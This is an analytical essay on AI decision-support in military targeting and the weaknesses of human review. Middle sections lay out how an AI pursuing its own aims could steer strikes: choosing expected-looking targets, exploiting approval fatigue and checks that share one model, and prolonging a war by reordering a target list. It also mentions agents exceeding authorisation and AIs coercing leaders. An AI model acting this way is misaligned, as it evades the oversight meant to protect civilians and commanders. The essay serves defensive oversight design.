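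Soldiers can refuse only what they recognise as wrong, which weakens this account's claim that an AI is less dangerous if it has to work through soldiers than if it has robots. Nobody has reported that the crew who fired at Minab knew there was a school at the coordinates. The freedom to refuse protects people from orders that soldiers find shocking, but does much less to protect them from false information about an ordinary-looking target.

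### Power without robots

Narayanan and Kapoor offer a more careful sceptical argument that doesn't depend on robots. They think the important question is how much power people give AI, and they define power as the ability to change one's environment. They accept that AI will probably keep becoming more capable, but think people can keep it from acquiring dangerous amounts of power. By their definition, a targeting model already has a little power, even though it has no body.

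They put little faith in having a person approve every decision. They say that in most settings this removes so much of the benefit of automation that either the person becomes a rubber stamp or a less safe competitor wins. They prefer audits, monitoring, limited access and automatic shut-offs. They also expect organisations to give a system consequential work only after it has proved reliable on less critical tasks, so a system that badly misreads its instructions would fail long before it became dangerous.

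Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly exclude military AI from their analysis, and the record in targeting is less reassuring than what they expect in other fields. The Israeli army reportedly approved using Lavender's lists without checks after a test in which one name in ten was wrong. Maven's users in Somalia disconnected its early software, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, but they discovered its faults during real operations.

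AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes several of their claims, including that advanced AI will spread slowly and that control is sufficient without alignment (making an AI's aims match what people want). Maven gives some support to each side on speed. Its detectors took about eight years to go from their first combat trial to the war with Iran. Claude was used in that war less than a year and a half after Palantir announced that it would offer the model on classified networks. Claude could spread faster partly because the platform, users and data connections already existed.

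### Faults, people and machines with aims

Suppose an army bombs the furniture company in the old rocket warehouse because software nominated it as a target. The software may be faulty and have misclassified furniture lorries as military trucks. A person may have manipulated it, for example a technician who altered its data because he had a grudge against the owner. Or the software may have had an aim of its own that the strike served.

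The aircrew would do the same thing in each case, and the log of approvals might look identical. A correction would make the difference easier to see. If the software is merely faulty, training it on more pictures of furniture lorries should remove most of the errors, whereas a person or machine with an aim would have a reason to pursue it by other means. One wrong strike is therefore very weak evidence of anyone's intentions, but a series of errors that consistently benefit the same party would be worth investigating.

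| Source of the error | Whose aim it serves | Status in targeting |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty software | Nobody's | Very probably has occurred |
| Commander who openly sets a threshold or definition | The commander's | Has reportedly occurred |
| Person who secretly alters the model, its data or its updates | That person's | No publicly known case |
| AI pursuing its own aims | The AI's | Hypothetical |

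Faulty software has very probably contributed to deaths. Given Lavender's reported error rate, at least one of the strikes on people it had marked very likely followed from a false score, although no public record links a named person's death to one.

When a commander openly lowers a threshold, his staff can object and investigators know whom to ask. A secretly steered targeting system would be harder to deal with because the officers who approve the strikes would not know whose purposes they were serving. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar warn of this in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), calling an AI's hidden allegiance to one person or a small group a "secret loyalty". They worry more that a leader who can replace soldiers and officials with loyal AI no longer needs many people to cooperate in a coup. A targeting system with a secret loyalty would still rely on soldiers, but it would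 mislead them about whose purposes they served.

An enemy can also steer a targeting system by manipulating the data it receives. Armies have long used dummy tanks to draw fire, and a dummy that fools a detector has the same effect. This is a limited form of secret steering, since the enemy doesn't control the model and may only make the other side waste a missile.

There is no public evidence that an AI has pursued its own aims in targeting. In several incidents in 2026, AI agents went beyond what they were authorised to do, which makes it harder to dismiss the idea that an AI might act outside its instructions. However, none of the publicly known cases seems to have involved a system that nominates targets.

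### What an AI with its own aims would need

An AI that wanted to control force through a targeting staff would need lasting aims, some knowledge of its place in the targeting process, errors that serve its aims, false claims that agree with other sources, and a staff that keeps acting on its outputs. If one of these were missing, the AI might still cause a single harmful strike, but a sustained campaign would be very difficult.

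| What it would need | Narrow image classifier | Large language model |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting aims | Very unlikely | Possible in principle, unproven in targeting |
| Knowledge of its place in the process | Almost none | Probably some |
| Errors that serve its aims | Only by chance | Conceivable if it had such aims |
| Agreement with independent sources | Only by chance | Easier where people rely on its summaries |
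| Continued human compliance | Depends on its record | Depends on its record and how convincing it sounds |

A classifier can have a lasting bias, such as labelling too many lorries as launchers, because the same trained model processes every picture. But if analysts start to reject those labels, it doesn't try other ways of getting lorries bombed. A large language model can follow a goal through a series of steps, at least while working on a task. It is much harder to tell whether any such model has aims that persist across tasks and that its developers didn't intend. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that researchers have observed some deceptive behaviour in leading models, but regard it as an engineering problem that developers can address by testing and monitoring.

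A classifier has very little information about its place in the process, because it gets the same pixels whether its label goes to an analyst's screen or to a loitering munition. A language model could probably work out that it was helping to select targets, since its training text may well include published targeting doctrine and articles about Maven, and its instructions may describe its job. To control the results, it would also need information about which nominations people approved and what the strikes destroyed. Whether a model gets this information depends on how engineers have connected it, and the public accounts of Maven don't make that clear.

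Even a system that makes many mistakes will rarely advance a particular aim by accident. Suppose a district has 1,000 buildings and destroying any of five would serve the AI's aim. If the army wrongly bombs ten buildings at random, it has about a one in 20 chance of hitting at least one of the five. An AI pursuing that aim would have to make its errors fall on those buildings much more often than they would by chance. Investigators could look for that pattern if they knew or could guess what the five buildings had in common.

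The false claims would also have to hold up when people compared them with other evidence. Neither a classifier nor a language model can make an intercepted call support a false label, but people may know the call only from the language model's summary. An analyst who checks a nomination against a summary from the same model is relying on one source, even if the screen lists six, and opening the original recording would give her a second. A false nomination would rarely pass a test like Israel's pre-war requirement that human intelligence confirm each Lavender prediction, if the human sources were independent of the software.

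Finally, people would have to keep complying. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews research on why people stop checking automated systems. Users who repeatedly approve an AI agent's requests develop "approval fatigue" and pay less attention to what they approve. People are also more likely to agree with a system when they see its answer before forming their own, and they sometimes take fluent writing as a sign of accuracy. A language model could therefore gain trust through its writing, which a yellow box can't do.

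Mitchell and colleagues also expect the problem to get worse with use, because people who no longer do a task lose the skill to judge whether the system did it well. They trace the idea to a 1983 paper by Lisanne Bainbridge, who called it an irony of automation. Their position paper discusses AI agents in general, with several examples from programmers who supervise coding tools. The same loss of skill seems likely among officers who read hundreds of summaries a week and seldom look at the reports behind them, although an army can drill and rotate its staff, which many companies don't do.

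Operators who approve an AI's recommendations because they are tired are still far from obeying it. Maven's users have switched off algorithms that performed badly, and the Pentagon ordered Claude's removal over a contract dispute. An AI that depended on tired operators' approval could lose its influence for reasons it had no part in.

### A warehouse and a headquarters

An army might use two targeting systems that each add false nominations to its daily target list. One nominates the army's own headquarters. The other nominates five garages and warehouses in enemy territory that look like the places the army has been bombing all month, and attaches a plausible note about trucks at night to each.

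The staff would probably approve some of the garages, because their commander has told them to find storage sites, the buildings are in enemy territory, and none of the staff has ever been inside one. The later offices would mostly accept the identification they were given, as with the furniture company.

A nomination of the force's own headquarters would be easier to catch. The analyst would recognise its name, the planner would see it among the friendly forces on the map, and the commander might be working in it. None of them would need to understand the software or have time to investigate. If five offices each had a 90 per cent chance of noticing the mistake, independently of the others, the nomination would get past all of them about once in 100,000 attempts. A pilot would then still have to agree to bomb the headquarters of his own side.

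So an officer with 20 seconds to approve a strike would rarely catch a wrong warehouse but would almost certainly stop an attack on the army's own command. An AI targeting system that depends on this approval can therefore steer force mainly toward things that the army already expects to strike.

An AI that wanted to overthrow its own side's government would have to get soldiers to attack people they know and have sworn to protect. Robots wouldn't have those loyalties unless someone built them in. The lack of robots is therefore a real obstacle to a coup by an AI, but a much weaker obstacle to misdirected killing in a war that people have already started.

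The line between expected and unexpected targets doesn't quite match the line between enemy and friend. Armies sometimes kill their own soldiers, usually because nobody realises who they are. A small patrol in the wrong valley may look like an enemy patrol, so a false nomination of it might pass review. But a hospital in enemy territory should be on the no-strike list, so its nomination might be stopped quickly if the list is up to date.

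Choosing among expected targets can also have large consequences. A War on the Rocks article describes a hypothetical enemy commander who is a lawful target but is in touch with a faction secretly exploring a ceasefire. Killing him would almost certainly end the talks. An AI could prolong the war by moving his name from 60th to third on a target list, without adding any false targets. Staff would not catch this by checking whether he was really a commander.

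British doctrine has a check suited to that case. A legal adviser considers whether the force could lawfully strike a target, and a policy adviser considers whether it should. The policy adviser might save the commander in the example, but only if she knew about the secret talks. An AI would also have to know about the talks to wreck them on purpose, and a system that sees only drone footage wouldn't know.

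### When expectations change

The headquarters is safe only while the army regards it as friendly. An army can change its view of whom it may strike, sometimes within weeks, as the Israeli army reportedly did when it widened its definition of a Hamas operative. A target nomination that would have surprised an analyst in September might have looked routine by November.

Software could influence such changes if staff also used language models to write the guidance. These models already reportedly help staff interpret an enemy's intentions. If planners wrote a model's view of which groups were hostile into the guidance, and analysts then checked the model's nominations against it, the two would match closely because both came from the same model. The commander would sign the guidance each time, and no single step would look like a transfer of power.

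Kulveit and colleagues describe a similar future for governments. Politicians would still formally make the decisions, but would ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the existing law says. They think competition would push states this way, since countries that relied on people for defence could fall behind those that gave more power to AI. Their account is about whole societies over a long period. It doesn't predict that a targeting system will turn on its own army, but it explains how people's expectations could change a lot without anyone deciding that they should.

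*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual accounts, points out that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Military use of AI has often been interrupted so far, including by Google's withdrawal from Maven and the order to remove Claude. Gradual change also gives people time to notice it. An army might drift from bombing barracks to bombing police stations, but the officers who approve the targets would have a strong motive to stop it from drifting on to its own headquarters, because that would threaten them.

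A crisis could change expectations much faster. If half an army mutinied, its headquarters might become a plausible target overnight. Soldiers might not know which commander was loyal, and a false report that rebels had taken the building could look like a true one. The human check would then be weak again, because the building would no longer be obviously friendly. Manson told Hendrix that the Pentagon officials she interviewed for her book always said a future war would come in which both sides used AI faster than humans can think. If that happened during a mutiny, there might be no time to telephone the building and ask who was in it.

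Even so, nominating a target wouldn't have created the mutiny. The AI would have to exploit an existing split or know how to cause one, which requires far more than access to a target list.

Sharing one model across several systems would weaken the check in another way. The one-in-100,000 figure depended on five offices checking for the mistake independently. If all five relied on the same map, and the map wrongly showed that the enemy had captured the headquarters, they would tend to all catch the mistake or all miss it. In the worst case, the chance of the nomination getting through would rise to one in ten. A single error copied to every office's screen would be enough to cause this, without the conspiracy among several AIs that Karnofsky imagines.

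Adding another AI as a checker might not help much. A War on the Rocks article suggests using AI as a "live red team" that challenges each recommendation on legal, ethical and strategic grounds. That could catch many errors that tired people miss. But a checker built on the same model and using the same map may accept the false nomination for the same reason the first system did. An officer who had been in the headquarters an hour earlier would be a better check than either system, because they would know first-hand what was there.

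Soldiers also obey orders that appear legitimate. Most don't examine the reasons for a strike, and an army couldn't function if they did. They trust that the order came from someone with the authority to give it. To a ship's crew firing at coordinates, even an attack on a friendly building might look ordinary. In that case, the main protection is the people who issue the order and those who can see what the target is.

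An AI has no rank, so its best way to get an apparently legitimate order issued would be through a person who has rank. Karnofsky suggests that AIs might use threats to make political leaders cooperate. A leader might also act for his own reasons and use AI to find opponents and plan operations against them. Soldiers would then receive genuine orders from a superior and have to decide whether to obey. Soldiers have faced that decision in many coups and have sometimes obeyed.

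## Rules and designs meant to keep the human decision real

Most government rules on military AI are meant for autonomous weapons and cover software like Maven only partly or not at all. They also barely address reviewers who approve targets they cannot check. An army could do more to prevent such approvals by changing how the review works, but researchers have tested few of the possible changes.

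### Rules for weapons

The main American rule is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, last updated in January 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The phrase has lacked a clear definition, as Liang (2026) notes in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Some flexibility is sensible, since a crew defending a ship may have seconds to decide about an incoming missile, while an analyst may have days to examine a house. But the phrase itself doesn't prevent a commander from deciding that 20 seconds is appropriate for the house.

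The directive applies to weapon systems, and Toh (2025) points out in *The Good, Bad and Really Weird AI Provisions* that its strictest safeguard, review by senior leaders, applies only to autonomous ones. A planner who picks a building in Maven and a crew who fire a Tomahawk at it aren't using an autonomous weapon, so the strike on the school in Minab would have fallen outside that safeguard even if an algorithm had proposed the target.

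President Trump ordered a rewrite of the directive on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to issue an update and required it to review the update every year after that. The memorandum also asked for AI systems that "respect the chain of command". It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the new version.

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a 2023 agreement that the United States promoted, applies more widely. Kahn and colleagues quote its training provision, under which states should train everyone who uses military AI or approves its use to understand a system's limits and to "mitigate the risk of automation bias". This clearly includes an analyst who approves Maven's nominations. Nearly 60 countries had endorsed the declaration by October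 2024, but it is not legally binding. Training also helps with only one of the conditions for substantive approval, knowing how the system fails, and does not give a reviewer with 20 seconds per target any more time.

United Nations talks on autonomous weapons have produced a similar provision. Under the negotiators' provisional text of May 2025, states are to "detect, correct or mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". To comply, a state might have to go beyond training and redesign its software or procedures. But the talks are about lethal autonomous weapons, so a government could accept the whole text without changing a decision-support system such as Maven. That is a little odd, because automation bias affects people who take advice, and people take far more advice from decision-support systems than from weapons that fire on their own. The negotiators also work by consensus, so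 a single government can block the text.

### What Congress has passed and what it hasn't

Section 1654 of the US defence act for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025, calls targeting for missile defence an "inherently governmental function" that only federal employees or the armed forces may perform. Toh explains that the section responds to companies that hoped to own a missile defence system and rent it to the Pentagon, and WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025) also describes it as a limit on missile defence contracts. The rule does not cover other targeting, so it does not affect Maven, although Palantir owns that software and licenses it to the Army. Even if the rule covered all targeting, it would only stop contractors from making the decision, and a soldier who accepted every nomination after two seconds would comply with it.

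Two other sections are more useful. Section 1061 requires the Pentagon to tell the congressional defence committees whenever it waives Directive 3000.09, why it did so, and how long it expects the waiver to last. Section 1533 orders a framework for assessing all the department's major AI systems, including how it tests them. This framework could well cover Maven. Kraus (2026), in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, warns that the Pentagon may implement it with less concern for safety than the wording suggests, because the department's AI strategy is more tolerant of risk.

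Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced the AI Guardrails Act on 17 March 2026. According to her office's *Slotkin Legislation Puts Common-sense Guardrails on DOD AI Use* (2026), it would ban the Pentagon from using autonomous weapons to kill without human authorisation and from using AI to spy on Americans or launch nuclear weapons. Responsible Statecraft quotes the provision on killing, which repeats the directive's undefined phrase about human judgment. That provision would hardly affect Maven, because a person already authorises each strike.

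Slotkin told NOTUS that she expected her bill to become part of the 2027 defence act (*Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon's Use of AI*). Liang reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee mostly used a different bill, by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. Slotkin still claimed credit for "first-ever guardrails" (*Slotkin Statement on Voting No in the Armed Services Committee*, 2026). But she voted against the defence bill, largely because it did nothing about the war in Iran. Her AI bill was still in committee in June, according to the bill tracker wtfvote.us (*AI Guardrails Act of 2026*, 2026).

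The Senate committee's text would do more for decision support than any of these measures, if its provisions on military AI apply to systems like Maven. Operators would have to be able to supervise and stop a system, and have adequate data to monitor it. The system would have to keep records of the data and logic behind its target selection. The Pentagon would collect reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, and study whether using AI erodes soldiers' skills. Its independent testing office would check that systems work in realistic conditions, although the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

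The committee kept the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". One specialist, Tsotniashvili, told Small Wars Journal (2026) that writing the directive into law was a step forward, but might preserve only the appearance of human control without ways to hold people accountable. The required records partly address this problem, provided someone outside the targeting staff can read them.

None of this is law yet. The House version leaves more to the Pentagon. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reported on 17 November that the two chambers still had to negotiate and pass a joint text. The act's contents still seemed unsettled in early December, judging by Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*. If the present Congress does not pass the bill, the provisions may return, because the Democrats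 won both chambers in November and Reed is in line to chair the Senate committee from January, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026).

### The line between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed over contract limits on how the military could use Claude. Anthropic's terms, which the Pentagon had previously accepted, restricted the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. On 9 January, Hegseth ordered a policy requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. According to CSIS, the Pentagon then asked Anthropic to add that wording and drop the two restrictions, and Anthropic refused.

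Anthropic argued that current models were too unreliable to fire weapons without a person, and that mass surveillance of Americans was incompatible with democratic values. The Pentagon held that the law, not the company supplying a model, should set the limits on how forces use it. Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, also said that the department had depended on one AI vendor on its classified networks and would never do so again. Critics of the administration have similar concerns about suppliers, and Toh mentions the fear that contractors could shut off or restrict missile defence systems for arbitrary reasons.

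The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which requires other contractors to remove Claude from their Pentagon work, and Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. Anthropic challenged the label in court, with mixed results by mid-2026. The June memorandum then extended the policy to the whole industry. It orders agencies to terminate contracts with AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026).

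Throughout the dispute, neither side's position ruled out using Claude in Maven to help people choose targets. Anthropic's restriction on weapons depended on whether a person approved the strike, and a person did. But if that person has no time or information to check the target, a mouse click is the only difference between the use Anthropic accepted and the one it refused. The click can still prevent obvious errors, since almost any officer would stop an attack on his own headquarters, but it does little to protect a misidentified warehouse. A supplier could ask for terms about the review itself, such as a minimum standard for logs or regular tests of how many errors reviewers catch. The reported terms do not seem to have included any such requirements.

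### Asking the reviewer first

An army could have reviewers record their own judgement before they see the machine's. In the warehouse case, the analyst would receive the location and the raw intelligence, but not the score, the label or the note about trucks at night. She would write down what she thought the building was before the software showed its answer. This makes her examine the evidence herself, which helps provide the independent information that substantive approval needs.

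The experimental evidence for having people answer before they see the advice is indirect. The research that Mitchell and colleagues reviewed favours this order, but no group in the aircraft or robot experiments saw the advice first, so those experiments can't show whether the order helped. In the aircraft task, the researchers also reminded participants of their first answer before the final choice. The robot experiment shows that recording a first answer isn't enough, because participants usually deferred to the advice anyway.

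If a reviewer judges targets before seeing the software's advice, an army would get more from her judgments by having a second analyst check each disagreement than by leaving her to resolve it alone. Suppose, using invented figures, that software nominates 1,000 targets and 100 of them are wrong. The reviewer judges 80 per cent of targets correctly, and her mistakes are unrelated to the software's. She will object to 80 of the wrong targets and 180 of the correct ones. If the second analyst spends ten minutes on each of these 260 disagreements and makes no mistakes, the work takes about 43 hours and 20 wrong targets get through instead of 100.

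The army could reduce the work by doing this with a random tenth of its nominations. It would catch far fewer errors, but it would still learn how often its staff would have chosen differently without the software. That comparison is needed to show how much the software influences the use of force.

### Planting known errors

Reviewers pay less attention when a system is nearly always right. An army could counter this by adding target nominations it knows are wrong, as airport security software inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of passengers' bags. If one real nomination in 100 is wrong and the army adds five false ones to every 100, about one in 18 of the nominations reviewers see will be wrong. Reviewers can also learn from the planted errors how the system fails, provided they are told afterwards what they missed.

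Lyell and Coiera's review of automation bias indirectly supports planting errors among the nominations that reviewers check, but no published study seems to have tested this with targeting staff. Reviewers might learn to recognise the planted errors, or become so suspicious that they reject many correct nominations.

Planted errors would also let the army estimate what share of errors a crew catches, which it can't learn from approval rates. If a crew catches 40 of 50 planted errors, its true catch rate for errors of that kind is probably between about two-thirds and nine-tenths. At five minutes each, the 50 reviews would take just over four hours of staff time. The result would apply only to similar errors, though. A crew that catches every timber lorry labelled as a launcher might still miss a school that an old record lists as a barracks.

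A false target planted to test reviewers could reach a weapon and get people killed if the software failed to withdraw it as soon as a reviewer approved it. An army could reduce this risk by using fictional places that match no real coordinates, but attentive reviewers might notice. It might be safer to plant errors only when analysts check labels, before anyone has assigned a weapon.

### Limiting approvals per hour

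A cap on how many targets each person may approve in an hour is meant to protect the time they have to review each one. With a cap of six, each target would get ten minutes on average. The cap is easy to enforce because the software can stop accepting approvals from anyone who reaches it.

The main burden would be staffing. At 10 minutes per target, approving 1,000 targets in a day would take about 167 hours, or 14 people working 12-hour shifts. An army able to mount the opening attack on Iran could surely find 14 more officers, though finding 14 with the right training and authority might be harder.

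There seems to be no experiment on whether capping the number of targets a reviewer may approve per hour makes targeting staff catch more errors. Under a cap of six, a reviewer could still approve all six in two minutes. A cap that counts only approvals also creates a bad incentive, because commanders who run short of approvals might simply raise the cap. They might instead press reviewers not to use approvals on doubtful cases, which would be good. An army would probably need to keep some reviewers in reserve for launchers that will disappear within minutes, since those decisions can't wait for the next hour.

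### Requiring a source the software didn't use

An army could require evidence from outside the system before anyone approves a target. The clearest known example is Israel's pre-war rule on Lavender, which required two pieces of human intelligence. Outside evidence gives reviewers the information they need to find an error, which they can't get by spending more time on the same nomination.

Independent verification has the best support in research, although not from research on targeting. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs against automation bias encourage people to engage critically with an output and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. An on-screen paragraph about why the software classified a building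 as holding rockets may therefore make the analyst more confident without helping her check the classification.

The requirement could slow a campaign considerably. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 100 of 1,000 nominations are wrong, and that a second source confirms 60 per cent of the correct targets but only 20 per cent of the wrong ones. The army could then strike 560 targets, of which 20 (3.6 per cent) would be wrong, but it would have to delay or give up 360 correct ones. That makes it tempting to relax the rule at the start of a war, as Israel reportedly did.

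The second source has to be independent, so two databases that copied the same old entry count as one source. It can be an image rather than a person. At Minab, a recent satellite picture might have been enough, and checking one takes much less time than finding an informant.

### Keeping logs for a later audit

Logs let investigators find out why a bad approval happened, though they can't stop it at the time. An officer who fears a penalty for refusing targets can also use them to show what evidence she had. A War on the Rocks essay cites the 2021 Kabul drone strike, where investigators reconstructed what the analysts had seen and assumed. It warns that armies can't learn from mistakes in this way if nobody can follow how an AI system came to nominate a target.

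A useful log would show the review times and sources that would help settle the dispute over Lavender, as well as what was on the reviewer's screen, whether anyone overruled her, which version of the model was running and what threshold it used. Jovana Davidovic, who studies military ethics at the University of Iowa, told Small Wars Journal that developers' decisions affect outcomes more as systems become more autonomous. An investigator can't assess those decisions without knowing which system the staff were using. If a language model nominated the target, the log should also include the documents the model received. Its written explanation is a poor substitute because it may not accurately describe how the model reached its answer.

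The software can record most of this automatically, so recording it would barely delay each strike. No experiment seems to have tested whether targeting staff review more carefully when they know that someone will audit them. Some might open every source for a second to make the log look good. An auditor could detect that by comparing the logs with how well the same staff caught planted errors. The larger obstacle is probably access, since armies classify these records and may not want outsiders to count their mistakes.

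### When a slower review costs lives

The military case against extra checks is that delay also kills people. If a reviewer spends ten more minutes on a rocket launcher, it may drive away and fire on a town or on friendly troops. The Pentagon makes a similar argument in its AI strategy, which Kraus quotes, though about fielding AI rather than reviewing individual strikes. It holds that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Even people who want limits on military AI accept part of the argument. Slotkin's office, in its summary *AI Guardrails Act* (2026), wants the Pentagon to field AI "at speed and at scale".

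Whether a check saves lives on balance depends on how many real targets escape in the meantime. Suppose software nominates 100 launchers, but ten are actually civilian lorries with two people in each. A ten-minute check would catch eight of the lorries and save 16 people. If 30 of the 90 real launchers escaped during the check and each later killed one person, the delay would lead to 30 deaths. If only ten escaped, it would lead to ten deaths, and the check would be worth making. This calculation counts deaths from the army's own missiles and deaths from the enemy's equally, which many people would dispute. The calculation is usually much easier for a warehouse, because it can't move during the check.

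The War on the Rocks essay replies that speed and oversight need not conflict. It accepts that existing reviews can't keep up with AI-enabled targeting, but proposes that governments redesign them with AI's help. Software could, for instance, find relevant precedents or warn that a strike might offend an ally. The essay also argues that restraint holds alliances together and that commanders have good reason to want such help, since a wrongful strike can end their careers or put them in prison. It presents no test of a redesigned review, so its claim that oversight could improve while keeping pace with the software is still a prediction.

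The prediction is most plausible when finding the evidence is the slow part of a check. If software put the newest satellite picture beside every nomination, an analyst could notice a school's soccer pitch in seconds. The prediction is less plausible when the evidence doesn't exist yet. If nobody knows who is inside a house, for example, faster software can't speed up an informant's report. Commanders could apply the slowest checks to fixed targets and complete many of them before a war. For a launcher that will be under a bridge in ten minutes, they could still use automatic logs, and they could test the crew with planted errors during quieter hours.
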